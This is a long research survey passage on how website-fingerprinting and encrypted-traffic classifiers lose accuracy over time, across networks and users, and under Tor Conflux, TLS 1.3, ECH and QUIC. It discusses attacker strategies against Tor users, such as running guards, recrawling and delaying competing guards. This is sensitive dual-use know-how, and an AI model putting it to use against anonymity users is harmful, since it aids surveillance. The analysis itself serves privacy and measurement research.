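*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) measured how website fingerprinting ages on Tor itself. The team ran a guard relay in Canada and collected more than 800,000 traces. They produced labeled visits by having their own clients in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom load about 100 chosen pages through the relay. The background traffic came from real users of the same relay, and the team recorded it without addresses or destinations.

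The classifier had to pick out visits to the chosen pages from that background and identify which page was visited. Researchers call this an open-world test. The closed-world tests described so far are much easier because every visit is to a site on the attacker's list.

Two measures matter here. Recall is the share of visits to listed pages that the model identifies correctly. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and it depends on how rare those visits are:

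π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

TPR is recall, WPR is the share of visits to listed pages that the model assigns to the wrong listed page, and FPR is the share of visits to unlisted pages that the model assigns to a listed page. The ratio r is the number of visits to unlisted pages for each visit to a listed page. Shadbeh's team mostly used r = 10 and combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

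For the aging test, they trained five attacks on visits from the British client and tested them on recordings made on the same client two and six months later. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which they trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada. All figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Attack | What it reads | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 6 | Australia to Canada |
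|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF (Robust Fingerprinting) | Cell counts per time slot | 97.2 | 90.7 | 75.4 | 4.6 |
| DF | Order of directions | 96.7 | 85.4 | 68.5 | 93.9 |
| Tik-Tok | Directions and timing | 95.6 | 82.7 | 65.3 | 87.2 |
| Holmes | Timing and direction patterns, for early detection | 96.6 | 74.0 | 62.2 | 0.9 |
| k-FP | Hand-designed statistics | 92.6 | 76.1 | 54.7 | 43.0 |

Even the most durable attack, RF, lost 22 points in six months. Most of the loss came from recall, which fell from 95.5 to 67.3 percent, so the old model missed about a third of the visits it should have detected. DF's recall fell further, from 95.0 to 58.0 percent. The team did not train fresh models at months 2 and 6, so we can't tell how much of these drops came from mismatch and how much from loss of information. In Shusterman's experiment, the performance of freshly trained models stayed flat, which suggests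 that most of the drop was mismatch.

Shadbeh and colleagues describe the best attacks as fairly robust to drift, partly because RF's precision fell only from 98.9 to 85.7 percent. That judgment depends heavily on r, the number of other visits for each visit to a listed page. RF's false-alarm rate rose from near zero to about 0.8 percent. For every 100 listed visits, this adds 8 false alarms at r = 10 and 80 at r = 100, against 67 correct identifications. By the formula above, precision at r = 100 would start at about 90 percent or better and end near 45 percent. An attacker looking for rare visits would have to replace the model much sooner than one would expect from the F1 scores, or raise its alarm threshold and miss even more visits.

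### Why the rankings differ between time and place

RF held up best over time but failed almost completely when the client moved to another country. DF, which doesn't use packet timing, did best across countries and second best over time.

RF failed because it divides a visit into short time slots and counts the cells in each, so a change in network delay moves cells into different slots. The round trip to the guard took about 223 milliseconds from Australia and 68 from Canada, a difference large enough to shift cells by three or four of RF's slots, which are about 44 milliseconds long. When the team widened the slots to 150 milliseconds, roughly the difference between the two round trips, RF's recall rose only from about 1 percent to 18 percent. They confirmed the sensitivity by adding a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds between cells in the test visits. RF's recall fell from about 98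 percent to 31 percent, while DF's fell by about 3 points.

The British client stayed in one place during the aging test, so its delays presumably stayed similar and the slots remained useful. Counts may also be less affected by small page edits than an exact sequence, because a few extra cells change only one or two counts but shift every later cell in the sequence. Whatever the reason, a good score after six months is little evidence of how a model will perform on a different network.

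An attacker can deal with the network problem by crawling from several places. All five attacks scored between 94 and 98 percent when trained and tested on combined visits from Australia and Canada.

### When Tor splits the traffic

Between two rounds of this recording, Tor added Conflux, a feature meant to relieve congestion. It splits one page load over two circuits that share an exit relay but usually start at different guards. An eavesdropper on the user's own line still sees all of the traffic, but an attacker who runs one of the guards sees only part of it. In about 65 percent of the recorded visits to listed pages, that part was less than half of the cells.

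The team trained DF on Conflux traffic from Australia and tested it on Conflux traffic from Canada. Its F1 score was 37.9 percent, down from 93.9 percent for the same pair of countries earlier. The list of pages had also changed, but such a large drop in a model trained on Conflux traffic must be mostly because some cells never passed through the attacker's guard, and recrawling the pages cannot recover them. RF did better when its training visits came from the United Kingdom, whose delay to the guard is close to Canada's, and reached 54.7 percent.

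Conflux sends more traffic through whichever circuit responds faster, so an attacker with a fast guard can recover much of the loss. Shadbeh's team simulated this by adding 128 milliseconds to the round trip between their Canadian client and every guard except their own. The median share of a page load that passed through their guard rose from 42 to 76 percent, and RF's recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent rose from 52.2 to 88.1 percent. Much of the gain came from capturing the start of the page load, which is especially distinctive.

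### Is stale data what stops the attacker?

Juarez's objection that the crawl might take longer than the data stays useful is weaker than it was in 2014. In the Australia-to-Canada test, DF reached 90 percent recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent with only 70 training visits per page. Covering 1,200 pages would then require 84,000 visits, which would take less than a day and a half at the pace of Rimmer's crawl. A longer list would probably need more visits per page, since more pages would resemble one another, and one site can have thousands of pages. But an attacker with a short list could recrawl it every week, and incremental learning, which updates an old model with a few new visits, would further reduce the crawling needed.

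In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) doubted that even fresh crawled visits were good training data. A crawler usually loads a fixed list of pages with one browser setup, while real users open inner pages, follow links and keep several tabs open. An attacker who runs an exit relay can instead record genuine visits, and can label them because the exit looks up each site's domain name. When the team did this, they protected users by replacing domain names with irreversible codes and storing no individual visits.

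Their classifier represented each site by the average of its past visits and assigned a new visit to the nearest average. After each guess, it added the visit to the correct site's average, so it trained continuously. Over one week in July 2020, it processed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 sites. Accuracy was above 95 percent when the attacker monitored five popular sites, below 80 percent for 25 sites, and around 60 percent for the full list of about 100.

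Those accuracies held steady for the week, and Cherubin and colleagues concluded that continuous training on genuine traffic counters drift. But a week is a short test. They also didn't compare the model with a frozen copy, so we don't know how much accuracy it would have lost without updates.

The evidence for training on genuine data comes from a second experiment, in which the team trained one model on crawled visits and another on genuine ones, then tested both on genuine traffic with five monitored sites. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all alarm thresholds, was 0.03 for the model trained on crawled visits and 0.52 for the model trained on genuine ones. These results are for the most favorable set of five sites; other sets scored as low as 0.02 even with genuine training data. The amount of data may explain part of the gap, because the crawler loaded each page only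 ten times, while each monitored site had at least 100 genuine visits.

Genuine data is also scarce for obscure sites, which may be the ones an attacker cares about most, even though fresh labels for popular sites arrive constantly. Of the sites seen at the exit in one day, 80 percent appeared only once. When the team monitored sites of varying popularity, the classifier missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites.

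Shadbeh and colleagues trained on crawled visits and got far better results than Cherubin's team, and they offer three possible reasons. First, Cherubin's team trained at the exit, where cells can arrive in a different order and with different timing than at the guard. Second, the team could label only the domain, so every page of a site fell into one class. Third, some classes had as few as ten training examples. The first reason is probably the least important, because Jansen and colleagues later corrected for the difference in position in simulation and still got a median F1 score of only 0.35.

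But the two teams also tested different things. Cherubin's low scores for crawled data came from tests on genuine users' visits. In Shadbeh's tests, the background was genuine, but every visit to a listed page came from a crawler much like the one that produced the training data. These results show that an attacker can find a crawler's visit among real ones. Shadbeh's team argues that a real visit would look similar, since Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives its users much the same settings, and since many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static. That is plausible for somebody who opens one page and reads it, but less so for somebody who interrupts the load or opens several tabs. The team says the next step is to test on real visits with page-level labels.

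A determined attacker who targets a short list of static pages can probably keep up with aging by recrawling them regularly. Broad surveillance of everything people do on Tor faces several other obstacles that fresh crawling would not remove.

### A new user instead of a new month

An attacker can recrawl a page every week but cannot easily browse it the way the victim does. To measure how much this matters, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, paid 30 people to browse 20 large websites, including YouTube, Amazon and Reddit, for over 100 hours in total. The participants used ordinary Chromium on a university network, without Tor, so packet sizes stayed visible. The team split the traffic into blocks of 5,000 packets and trained nine models to identify the site each block came from.

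F1 scores ranged from 58.3 to 80.0 percent when blocks from the same people appeared in both training and test data, but only from 25.4 to 50.5 percent when the team left one participant out of training and tested on that person. Individual models lost between 24 and 35 points. Some of this loss occurred because the first test was easier, since a random split can put neighboring blocks from one browsing session in both training and test data.

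DF lost 29.5 points here when tested on an unfamiliar user and 28.2 points after six months of aging at the Tor guard. The losses are similar in size, although the tests differ too much for the close match to mean anything. A model newly trained on other people's browsing may do no better on a new user than a six-month-old model does on the crawler that supplied its training data.

Models trained on a script's visits did even worse, scoring at most 9.6 percent on the human participants' traffic, and most scored under 4 percent. Random guessing among the 20 sites would be right 5 percent of the time. The same models had scored between 81.5 and 98.9 percent on the script's own traffic. This agrees with Cherubin's result for crawled data, although these sites are an extreme case because people scrolled, searched and watched videos on them, often for more than ten minutes without leaving the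 page.

Song and colleagues then had AI agents browse as different kinds of user, such as a price-conscious shopper, and added that traffic to the human training data. On a smaller task with five sites, one model's accuracy on an unfamiliar person rose from 53.6 to 77.3 percent. At least that much of the loss came from a mismatch between the training data and the person's traffic, since the test packets were the same before and after.

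## What happens when protocols encrypt handshake fields or traffic moves to QUIC?

A protocol change can alter the traffic of thousands of sites even if their pages stay the same. Since 2018, TLS 1.3 has encrypted the server's certificate, browsers have begun to shuffle the fields of the ClientHello, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) has started to hide the server's name, and HTTP/3 has moved much web traffic from TCP to QUIC. How much these changes degrade a classifier depends mostly on which parts of the traffic it uses.

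### TLS 1.3 and the certificate

In a full TLS 1.2 handshake, the server sends its certificate unencrypted, so an observer can read the site's name there as well as in the SNI. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate and leaves only its approximate size visible.

TLS 1.3 also closed a smaller leak, the initialization vector that TLS 1.2 sends with each record to vary the encryption. In *Machine Learning Interpretability Meets TLS Fingerprinting*, Jafari Siavoshani, Khajehpour and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on traffic from more than 70 websites, masked the bytes that the classifiers relied on most, then retrained and repeated. They found that the handshake leaked the most information, followed by each record's length field and the initialization vector. In TLS 1.3, both ends compute the vector instead of sending it, but the record lengths are still readable.

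Encrypting handshake fields or moving traffic to QUIC favors models that read packet lengths over models that read bytes. Guan and colleagues trained both kinds on two datasets. USTC-TFC contains malware and ordinary app traffic from 2011 to 2016, almost all of it unencrypted. CipherSpectrum contains TLS 1.3 traffic from visits to 41 websites in 2024, and they removed the SNI from it. ET-BERT, which reads bytes, was 96.8 percent accurate on the old traffic and 42.8 percent on the new. FS-Net, which reads only packet lengths and directions, was 78.7 and 86.4 percent accurate. These gaps do not measure the effect of TLS 1.3 alone, because the tasks differ and malware's short, repetitive exchanges give a length model little information. But ET-BERT was probably reading unencrypted content in the old traffic. Wickramasinghe and colleagues warn that researchers still rely on datasets from before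 2018, whose unencrypted traffic and abandoned ciphers produce deceptive results.

A change of cipher within TLS 1.3 can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Guan's team trained their own transformer, FLARE, on the part of CipherSpectrum that uses the AES-128-GCM cipher. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent on that cipher, 64.2 percent on AES-256-GCM and 71.3 percent on ChaCha20-Poly1305. When the team trained it on the other two ciphers, it reached 98.1 and 99.6 percent on them, so nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test ciphers.

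The size of the loss is strange because all three ciphers add 16 bytes to a record, so a page produces records of the same lengths under each. The AES-256 suite does lengthen one handshake message in each direction by 16 bytes, but the ChaCha20 suite doesn't. Either the recordings differed in some other way, or FLARE had learned from unencrypted fields that vary with the cipher.

### Shuffled extensions

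A ClientHello carries a list of extensions, including the server name, the key share and the supported protocol versions. For years, each browser or TLS library sent them in a fixed order, which helped identify the program that opened the connection. JA3, a fingerprinting method released in 2017, hashes the TLS version, ciphers, extensions and two elliptic-curve lists into a short code, keeping the order in which the client sends them.

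In 2023 Chrome began shuffling its TLS extensions in every connection to keep servers and network equipment from depending on their order. Sixteen extensions have about 21 trillion possible orders, so a single browser now produces a practically unlimited number of JA3 codes. JA4, which appeared later that year, sorts the ciphers and extensions before hashing, so every order gives the same code. Sorting the extensions loses no useful information about Chrome, whose order is already random, but it removes a clue that could help identify programs that still use a fixed order.

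Both methods identify software rather than websites, but the shuffling also affects site classifiers that read bytes. A model trained before 2023 could rely on the key share being at roughly the same position in every Chrome handshake, but that position now changes each time. Training on shuffled handshakes removes the model's dependence on the order. A packet-length model doesn't need this training, because shuffling doesn't change the message's length.

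### One ClientHello before and after ECH

ECH encrypts the revealing fields. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, describes the procedure. The client first fetches the server's ECH key from the Domain Name System (DNS), which also gives it the server's address. It then encrypts the real ClientHello with that key and puts it, as an extension, inside an outer ClientHello that names only a public front, usually the hosting provider.

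The ClientHello from the "ping" connection is 253 bytes long. If Cloudflare, a large hosting and security company, served the site and the ECH extension took 254 bytes, the outer name would be one character shorter than the real one and the message would grow to 506 bytes.

| What the observer sees | Before ECH | After ECH |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | example.ulfheim.net | cloudflare-ech.com |
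| Application protocols, if listed | The client's real list | Real list encrypted, perhaps a generic one outside |
| ECH extension | None | 254 bytes, mostly ciphertext |
| Lengths and directions | +253, −1361, +80, +26, −478, −26 | +506, −1361, +80, +26, −478, −26 |

A byte-based model no longer receives the 19-character name that identified one site. Instead, it receives an 18-character name that more than a million domains can share, by Hajda's count, and a block of ciphertext that changes with every connection. A model that relied on the original name might now give all of these sites the same label.

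For a model that takes six packet lengths as input, only the ClientHello packet's length has changed. The ClientHello still fits into one packet, so the other five lengths keep their positions, and the page is as large as before.

A model trained on recent browser traffic has probably already seen many of the longer ClientHellos that ECH produces. Browsers that support ECH add a dummy ECH extension filled with random bytes when they connect to a server without it. This practice, called GREASE, is meant to stop network equipment from blocking ECH, because a filter that dropped every message with the extension would also drop ordinary traffic.

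### How much accuracy does the hidden name cost?

Shamsimukhametov, Kurapov and colleagues (2022), in *Is Encrypted ClientHello a Challenge for Traffic Classification?*, found that the leading classifiers of the time got significantly worse under ECH. The team then gave a random forest the bytes of the ClientHello and ServerHello that remain readable. It classified better than the older models and ran three times faster. A second version, which also extracts particular handshake metadata, made a third as many errors as the older models. Many of the older models' errors under ECH must therefore have come from poor use of the remaining bytes. But those bytes mostly describe the client's and server's software, so the new models will probably need retraining as that software changes.

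Guan's team also ran a test without the server name, this time both training and testing all the models on traffic with no readable SNI. They used three datasets: CipherSpectrum, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 (51 sites recorded in 2021) and VisQUIC (16 sites or servers recorded over QUIC in 2023 and 2024). For CSTNET, they removed the whole ClientHello and every packet before it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

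| Model | What it reads | CipherSpectrum, all ciphers | CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | VisQUIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPacket | Bytes | 15.6 | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| ET-BERT | Bytes | 42.8 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| YaTC | Bytes, several packets side by side | 94.0 | 87.5 | 62.1 |
| FS-Net | Lengths and directions | 86.4 | 84.0 | 77.7 |
| FLARE | Header fields, lengths and directions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 83.5 |

The scores show that plenty of information remains without the name, at least when the flow is known to belong to one of a few dozen sites. The team did not run the same models with the name left in, so the scores don't show how much information was lost by removing it.

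YaTC's high scores on the first two datasets seem to contradict the idea that byte models suffer most. Guan and colleagues attribute the scores to YaTC's layout, which lets it compare packets. Readable headers probably help too. Huang and colleagues tested byte models on CipherSpectrum after removing the payload, the raw TCP sequence numbers and several fields that vary with the device or session, and those models scored far lower. Their own model performed well even on a 120-site version of the CSTNET data, reaching 83.8 percent macro-F1.

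Guan's team tested what FLARE depended on by removing its components one at a time. Removing the header-field component lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CipherSpectrum and 4.0 on CSTNET, while removing the component for lengths and directions lowered it by 14.4 and 12.7 points. They then also masked the length fields in the IP and TCP headers, and FLARE still scored 71.7 and 45.3 percent. They conclude that the other header fields carry useful information beyond length. That may be right, but the test apparently left in two other sources of information about length, which are the length field of each TLS record and TCP's sequence numbers, which rise with every byte sent.

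Guan and colleagues also masked one header field at a time in the test traffic, without retraining the model. The fields were the IP identification number, the checksum, and TCP's sequence number, acknowledgment number and window size. No mask lowered accuracy by more than 1.6 points, and masking the checksum raised accuracy on CSTNET by 1.3 points. They conclude that FLARE does not rely heavily on any of these fields. That holds for each field alone, but several carry overlapping information. The sequence and acknowledgment numbers both track how many bytes have passed, so masking one leaves the other available.

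These masks are also of little use for predicting the effect of ECH, which leaves all five fields readable. They are more relevant to QUIC, because traffic that moves to it loses TCP's sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and window size all at once, but the team did not test masking those three fields together.

Guan's and Huang's teams both imitated ECH by deleting fields from ordinary handshakes. Real ECH traffic also has longer ClientHellos, and it comes only from certain browsers and hosting companies. A model applied to real ECH traffic would probably lose somewhat more accuracy than the models in these tests did.

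### How widely is ECH used?

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, published ECH as a standard in March 2026. Chrome and Firefox had already turned ECH on by default by the end of 2023, and Cloudflare turned it on for free-tier customers in August and September 2024. In early 2026, Safari still had it off by default, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use, still did not support it.

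Hajda's team scanned 13.4 million domains over six months. On February 19, 2025, 1.1 million of them, or 8.2 percent, offered ECH, and Cloudflare served 99.99 percent of those. For now, Cloudflare's settings largely determine how much ECH traffic a classifier has to process. When Cloudflare briefly switched ECH off in late August 2024, the number of domains offering it dropped sharply.

Domain counts are a poor measure of traffic, since a small blog counts as much as a video service. Firefox usage data, which Hajda's team analyzed for April to September 2025, is more informative. At least one in five Firefox users made a genuine ECH connection on a given day, but over TCP, dummy ECH extensions outnumbered genuine ones by about a hundred to one. Most Firefox handshakes over TCP therefore still exposed the real server name in mid-2025.

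ECH can also leave parts of a page load exposed. Using an automated Firefox, the team checked 150,778 domains that offered ECH and found 5,207 where subdomains such as www, cdn or api repeatedly failed to use it. An observer who reads "cdn.example.com" in one of those connections can infer the site even if the first connection hid its name. Some servers outside Cloudflare also used their own name as the unencrypted outer name, which reveals what ECH is meant to hide.

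### From TCP to QUIC

The web made a similar change earlier, when it moved from HTTP/1.1 to HTTP/2. HTTP/2 interleaves requests and compresses repeated request headers, and Chen and colleagues list the shrinking headers among the features that confuse classifiers. *A hands-on gaze on HTTP/3 security through the lens of HTTP/2* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers served the same content over both protocols. Fingerprinting accuracy was 80 to 99 percent over HTTP/1.1 and 74.2 percent over HTTP/2 with server push, where the server sends files before the browser requests them. If the attack's classifier was trained on HTTP/2 traffic, the lower accuracy reflects a loss of information. Chrome has since dropped server push, so the result may not apply to today's HTTP/2.

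HTTP/3 changes more because it runs over QUIC instead of TCP, so a program that looks for TLS records inside a TCP stream finds neither. In QUIC, acknowledgments and other control messages are encrypted and vary in length, while TCP puts them in readable headers of fairly regular size. QUIC also combines the transport and encryption handshakes, which saves a round trip.

In *Website Fingerprinting in the Age of QUIC*, Smith, Mittal and Perrig (2021) measured how a move from TCP to QUIC affects trained classifiers. They loaded 100 web pages 100 times over each protocol, along with about 16,000 other pages as background. All traffic went through a VPN, so the observer could see only packet sizes, directions and timing. They trained four classifiers on TCP visits and tested them on an even mix of TCP and QUIC. They also trained and tested the classifiers on QUIC alone.

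| Classifier | Trained on TCP: points of recall lost when half the visits used QUIC | Trained and tested on QUIC: recall compared with TCP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Var-CNN | 47 | +1.6 |
| k-FP | 37 | +2.6 |
| p-FP(C) | 27 | +4.7 |
| DF | 23 | +0.2 |

Half of the test visits still used TCP, so the loss among QUIC visits must have been about twice as large as the overall loss. Var-CNN missed 4,801 of 5,000 QUIC visits to the listed pages, or 96 percent, but only 224 of 5,000 TCP visits. The loss came entirely from the mismatch between training and test traffic, since every classifier did at least as well after training on QUIC as it had on TCP. However, k-FP's gain probably comes from features that Smith's team added.

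The missing round trip explains part of the degradation. Over TCP, the client sends an opening packet, then its ClientHello, then its request for the page. Over QUIC, it can start with the ClientHello, so the request comes one burst earlier. Smith and colleagues ranked 3,043 features by how much k-FP's random forest used them. The size of the third outgoing burst ranked first for QUIC and 225th for TCP, while the size of the fourth ranked 301st for QUIC and 88th for TCP. A model trained on TCP therefore relies more on the fourth burst, although the third is more useful for QUIC. Overall packet counts kept similar ranks under both protocols. *Website fingerprinting on early QUIC traffic*, another study from 2021, uses the term "features transferability" when a feature that works on one protocol also works on another.

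An operator could easily overlook such a failure. Var-CNN classified nearly all QUIC traffic as background, so it raised fewer alarms, and most of them were correct. Only seven of 24,300 QUIC visits to background pages triggered a false alarm.

The obvious remedy is to train on both protocols. An attacker has to do this anyway, because browsers may try both and keep the faster, and a page that loads over QUIC often includes files from servers that support only TCP. With the training set held at the same size, mixing the protocols lowered DF's precision by 13.4 points and that of the other three classifiers by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Recall barely changed, except in p-FP(C), where it fell 11 points. These losses may have occurred because each protocol had only half as many examples, in which case more data would help.

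Smith's team recorded this traffic before the final QUIC standard appeared in 2021. At the time, QUIC carried between 2.6 and 10 percent of internet traffic, depending on where it was measured. Guan and colleagues, citing Cloudflare's measurements, report that TLS 1.3 and QUIC made up a substantial share of secure web traffic by July 2026. A model trained only on TCP traffic would now miss far more traffic than it would have in 2020.

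FLARE's lower score on VisQUIC is partly due to a cap of 500 flows per class on the training data. Lifting the cap raised accuracy by 5.0 points, to about 88.5 percent. The sites and recording methods also differ between the datasets. Smith's comparison is better evidence on whether QUIC is harder to classify, because it used the same pages over both protocols.

### Losing the labels

Retraining can undo most of these losses only if someone can label the new traffic. The mobile and Czech datasets took their labels from the SNI, as most large collections do. When a connection uses ECH, the readable name is the provider's. Using that name as the label would group thousands of unrelated sites under "cloudflare-ech.com", while discarding those flows would leave the next model without examples of ECH traffic to train on.

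Operators also use the SNI to check a deployed model, by comparing its predictions with the names in a sample of live flows. Suppose 80 percent of flows show their names and the rest use ECH. If the model classifies 90 percent of the named flows correctly but only half of the ECH flows, its real accuracy is 82 percent. Its measured accuracy is 90 percent, because the check covers only named flows. If ECH spreads to half of all flows, real accuracy falls to 70 percent while measured accuracy stays at 90.

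Commercial inspection systems offer another source of labels. Kahana, Stein and Glickman, in *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications*, used one from Allot to label 136 million connections on a mobile network in September 2024. They trained their models only on features that ECH leaves visible. The inspection system combines many rules, which Allot updates every two weeks, and identifies about 95 percent of connections. But the team discarded 31 million connections that it could not identify well enough. If ECH had hidden the server names in some of these, the test excluded traffic that the classifier is meant to handle.

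Server addresses remain readable under ECH, but they make poor labels because the busy ones serve many apps at once. In Kahana's training data, 91 percent of server addresses each served only one app, but those addresses received only about 10 percent of connections.

Unencrypted DNS lookups can reveal some of the site names that ECH hides. Hajda and colleagues stress that ECH protects a site's name only if the client also encrypts the preceding DNS lookup. On Kahana's network, 47 percent of recorded connections were unencrypted DNS lookups, so an operator there could have matched many connections to the names users had just looked up. This method helps less with browsers that encrypt their lookups, which are also the most likely to use ECH effectively.

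The remaining option is to generate traffic on devices the operator controls, where the label is known in advance. Chen and colleagues put the average output of such a device at under 10 megabits per second, while one slot of the equipment at the edge of a backbone network can handle 400 gigabits per second, at least 40,000 times as much. Even a large set of devices would cover few apps and few ways of using them. Such narrow coverage can make models fail in practice, as Song and colleagues' script-trained models did on real people's traffic.

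## Can a change in one server certificate disrupt a classifier within a week?

In November 2022, two classifiers tested on traffic from the Czech research network lost 9 and 13 points of accuracy from one week to the next. The most likely cause is that Google had added two domain names to a certificate, making it larger. QUIC encrypts certificates, but the classifiers' inputs included the sizes of the packets that carried this one.

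Luxemburk, Hynek and Čejka (2023), in *Encrypted traffic classification*, found the drop in CESNET-QUIC22, the four-week recording that Guan's team later used. It contains 153 million flows from 102 services, 27 of them run by Google. The researchers trained the models on the first week, October 31 to November 6, and tested them on each of the next three. Two models, a convolutional network and LightGBM (boosted decision trees), received the size, direction and timing of each flow's first 30 packets, along with statistics for the whole flow. A third model used only the server's address.

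The team then retrained the network and the trees with the first eight packets blanked out. Recall in the table is the unweighted average across services.

| Model | Accuracy, week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Recall, week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86.27 | 72.79 | 72.35 | 84.02 | 78.59 | 78.75 |
| Boosted trees | 87.34 | 77.89 | 76.88 | 80.65 | 76.84 | 76.44 |
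| Network without first eight packets | 87.96 | 84.81 | 84.32 | 79.63 | 77.78 | 77.33 |
| Trees without first eight packets | 87.40 | 83.81 | 83.09 | 76.14 | 74.17 | 73.84 |
| Server address | 69.17 | 69.16 | 67.82 | 71.81 | 70.05 | 69.11 |

Daily scores show that the network's average recall on Google services fell from about 92 to 67 percent during week 2, while its recall on other services stayed stable. Twelve of the 27 Google services lost more than 20 percent of their recall, and five lost more than 50 percent. Google supplied about 56 percent of the flows, so a 25-point fall there would lower overall accuracy by about 14 points, enough to explain practically all of the network's 13.48-point drop.

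The models could still identify the traffic as Google's. In the new errors, they mistook one Google service for another, such as Google Play for Google Analytics. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.32 to 97.68 percent when a label naming any service from the right company counted as correct.

### From the fifth packet to the certificate

To find the cause, Luxemburk's team first looked at which inputs the network used most. They averaged the results of SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the model's inputs. Packet sizes mattered more than timing or direction, and the size of the fifth packet mattered most. The team took this packet to be part of the server's certificate, because servers send their certificates at about that point.

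The recording contains no certificates, so the researchers checked Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of certificates issued by authorities. On November 1, Google had added two domains to its certificate for google.com subdomains, which made it longer. If Google took about a week to install the new certificate on its servers, the new size would have first appeared in week 2, after the models had been trained on the old one.

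The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the same logs, this certificate changed size eight times between November 1 and the end of February, or about once every 15 days. A drop on almost any date would have had a fair chance of coming a week or two after a size change.

The experiment with the blanked-out packets is more convincing. Without the first eight packets, the network's drop between weeks 2 and 3 shrank from 13.48 to 3.15 points, and the trees' drop shrank from 9.45 to 3.59. Most of the loss therefore came from something in those packets that no longer reliably identified the service. The change was probably on Google's side, because other companies' services stayed stable. A new version of Chrome, for example, would have affected visits to other sites too.

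But besides the certificate, the first eight packets contain the ClientHello, the server's other handshake messages, acknowledgments and sometimes the first request. If Google had changed how its servers divide handshake messages among packets, the experiment would probably have produced similar results. The certificate is the best explanation because its growth is confirmed in the logs, but nobody recorded which certificate Google's servers were sending that week.

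The existing data could be used to check this explanation further, because CESNET-QUIC22 keeps the server name of every flow and a certificate lists the names it covers. If the explanation is right, the 12 services that lost the most recall should mostly be covered by the longer certificate. The study does not report this comparison. Another test would be to subtract the added bytes from the packets in week 3 and see whether the old model's performance recovers.

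The remaining 3 or so points may be ordinary drift. Some may also come from the certificate, because the team left the flow statistics unchanged. Those statistics include the total bytes sent in each direction, which a longer certificate increases even after the packets that carried it are removed from the sequence.

### Why the network lost more than the trees

A convolutional network can probably measure the certificate more precisely. Suppose the certificate is split across packets 4 and 5, with 1,200 bytes in one and 700 in the other. In another flow, an extra acknowledgment arrives first and pushes the certificate to packets 5 and 6. QUIC encrypts its acknowledgments, so they cannot be left out of the recording. A filter that adds the sizes of neighboring packets outputs 1,900 bytes for both flows.

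A decision tree treats each packet position as a separate input and compares one input at a time with a threshold. It would need separate rules for packets 4, 5 and 6, and it cannot easily add two of them.

That precision becomes a weakness when the size changes. If the certificate grows by 40 bytes, the filter gets 1,940, which the network may have learned to associate with a different Google service. But a tree with a rule such as "packet 5 is longer than 600 bytes" would still give the same answer.

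Luxemburk's team proposed this explanation but left testing it to future work. Another possible explanation is that the trees relied almost equally on packet sizes and flow statistics, while packet sizes were six times as important as flow statistics to the network. Both explanations fit the finding that, with the first eight packets excluded, the network's performance no longer fell more than the trees' did.

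Removing those packets also reduced the standard deviation of week 3 accuracy across the network's five training runs from 4.08 to 0.28 points. Networks with the same design evidently depended on the handshake to different degrees, so an operator who trained only one could have lost noticeably more or less than 13 points.

### What it costs to ignore the handshake

In all three test weeks, the network with the first eight packets blanked out had the highest accuracy, while the original network had the highest recall, even after the drop. In week 2, blanking out those packets lowered average recall by 4.4 points for the network and 4.5 for the trees.

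The two measures disagree because accuracy counts every flow equally, and more than half of the flows were Google's. Recall is averaged over services, so a small Czech shop matters as much as YouTube. In week 3, the network's average recall was only 0.8 points lower without the handshake. Google's services almost certainly gained from removing it, so the other services, for which certificate size was still useful, must have lost more than 0.8 points on average.

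The better version therefore depends on the job. An operator measuring how much traffic each large service produces should probably leave the handshake out, while someone looking for less common services would do better to keep it and retrain when the scores fall.

Accuracy also depends on how the team sampled the traffic. Luxemburk and colleagues say in their paper on the dataset that they kept only some of the traffic from the busiest services, as in the year-long TLS recording. So Google's share of the live traffic was probably larger than 56 percent, and if so, accuracy would have dropped more on the live network.

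Ignoring the handshake also delays classification, so a router that has to classify a video call within its first few packets cannot discard eight of them.

### Classifying by address instead

The third model is hardly machine learning. It counted how often each service appeared at each server address during the training week, then labeled each later flow with the most common service at its server address. For an address it had never seen, it tried a small block of neighboring addresses. If that failed too, it returned no label, which counted as an error.

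The address-based classifier's accuracy fell by only 1.35 points between weeks 2 and 4, because a longer certificate doesn't change a server's address. But its overall accuracy was never very high, and recall varied widely by service. For 58 of the 102 services, recall was above 99 percent and fell by less than a point. For another 24, it was below 10 percent in every week, mainly because they shared addresses with other services.

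This model also fails more abruptly than the others. Luxemburk's team reports that recall fell to zero for three services that changed all their addresses during the test, although their table shows 1.66 percent for one of them in the last week. All three used Cloudflare, which may reassign addresses fairly often.

| Service | Address model, week 2 | Address model, week 4 | Network, week 2 | Network, week 4 |
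|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alza (online shop) | 99.99 | 0.00 | 85.75 | 86.54 |
| Mentimeter (presentations) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 69.58 | 71.34 |
| Kiwi.com (flights) | 32.14 | 1.66 | 87.38 | 76.46 |
| doi.org (links to research papers) | 99.98 | 99.99 | 91.28 | 68.02 |

The network still recognized Alza and Mentimeter as well as before, since moving a site to a new address need not change its packets. For doi.org, by contrast, the address model stayed almost perfect while the network lost 23 points, nearly all of them in week 4. doi.org is not a Google service, so something besides Google's certificate also changed that month.

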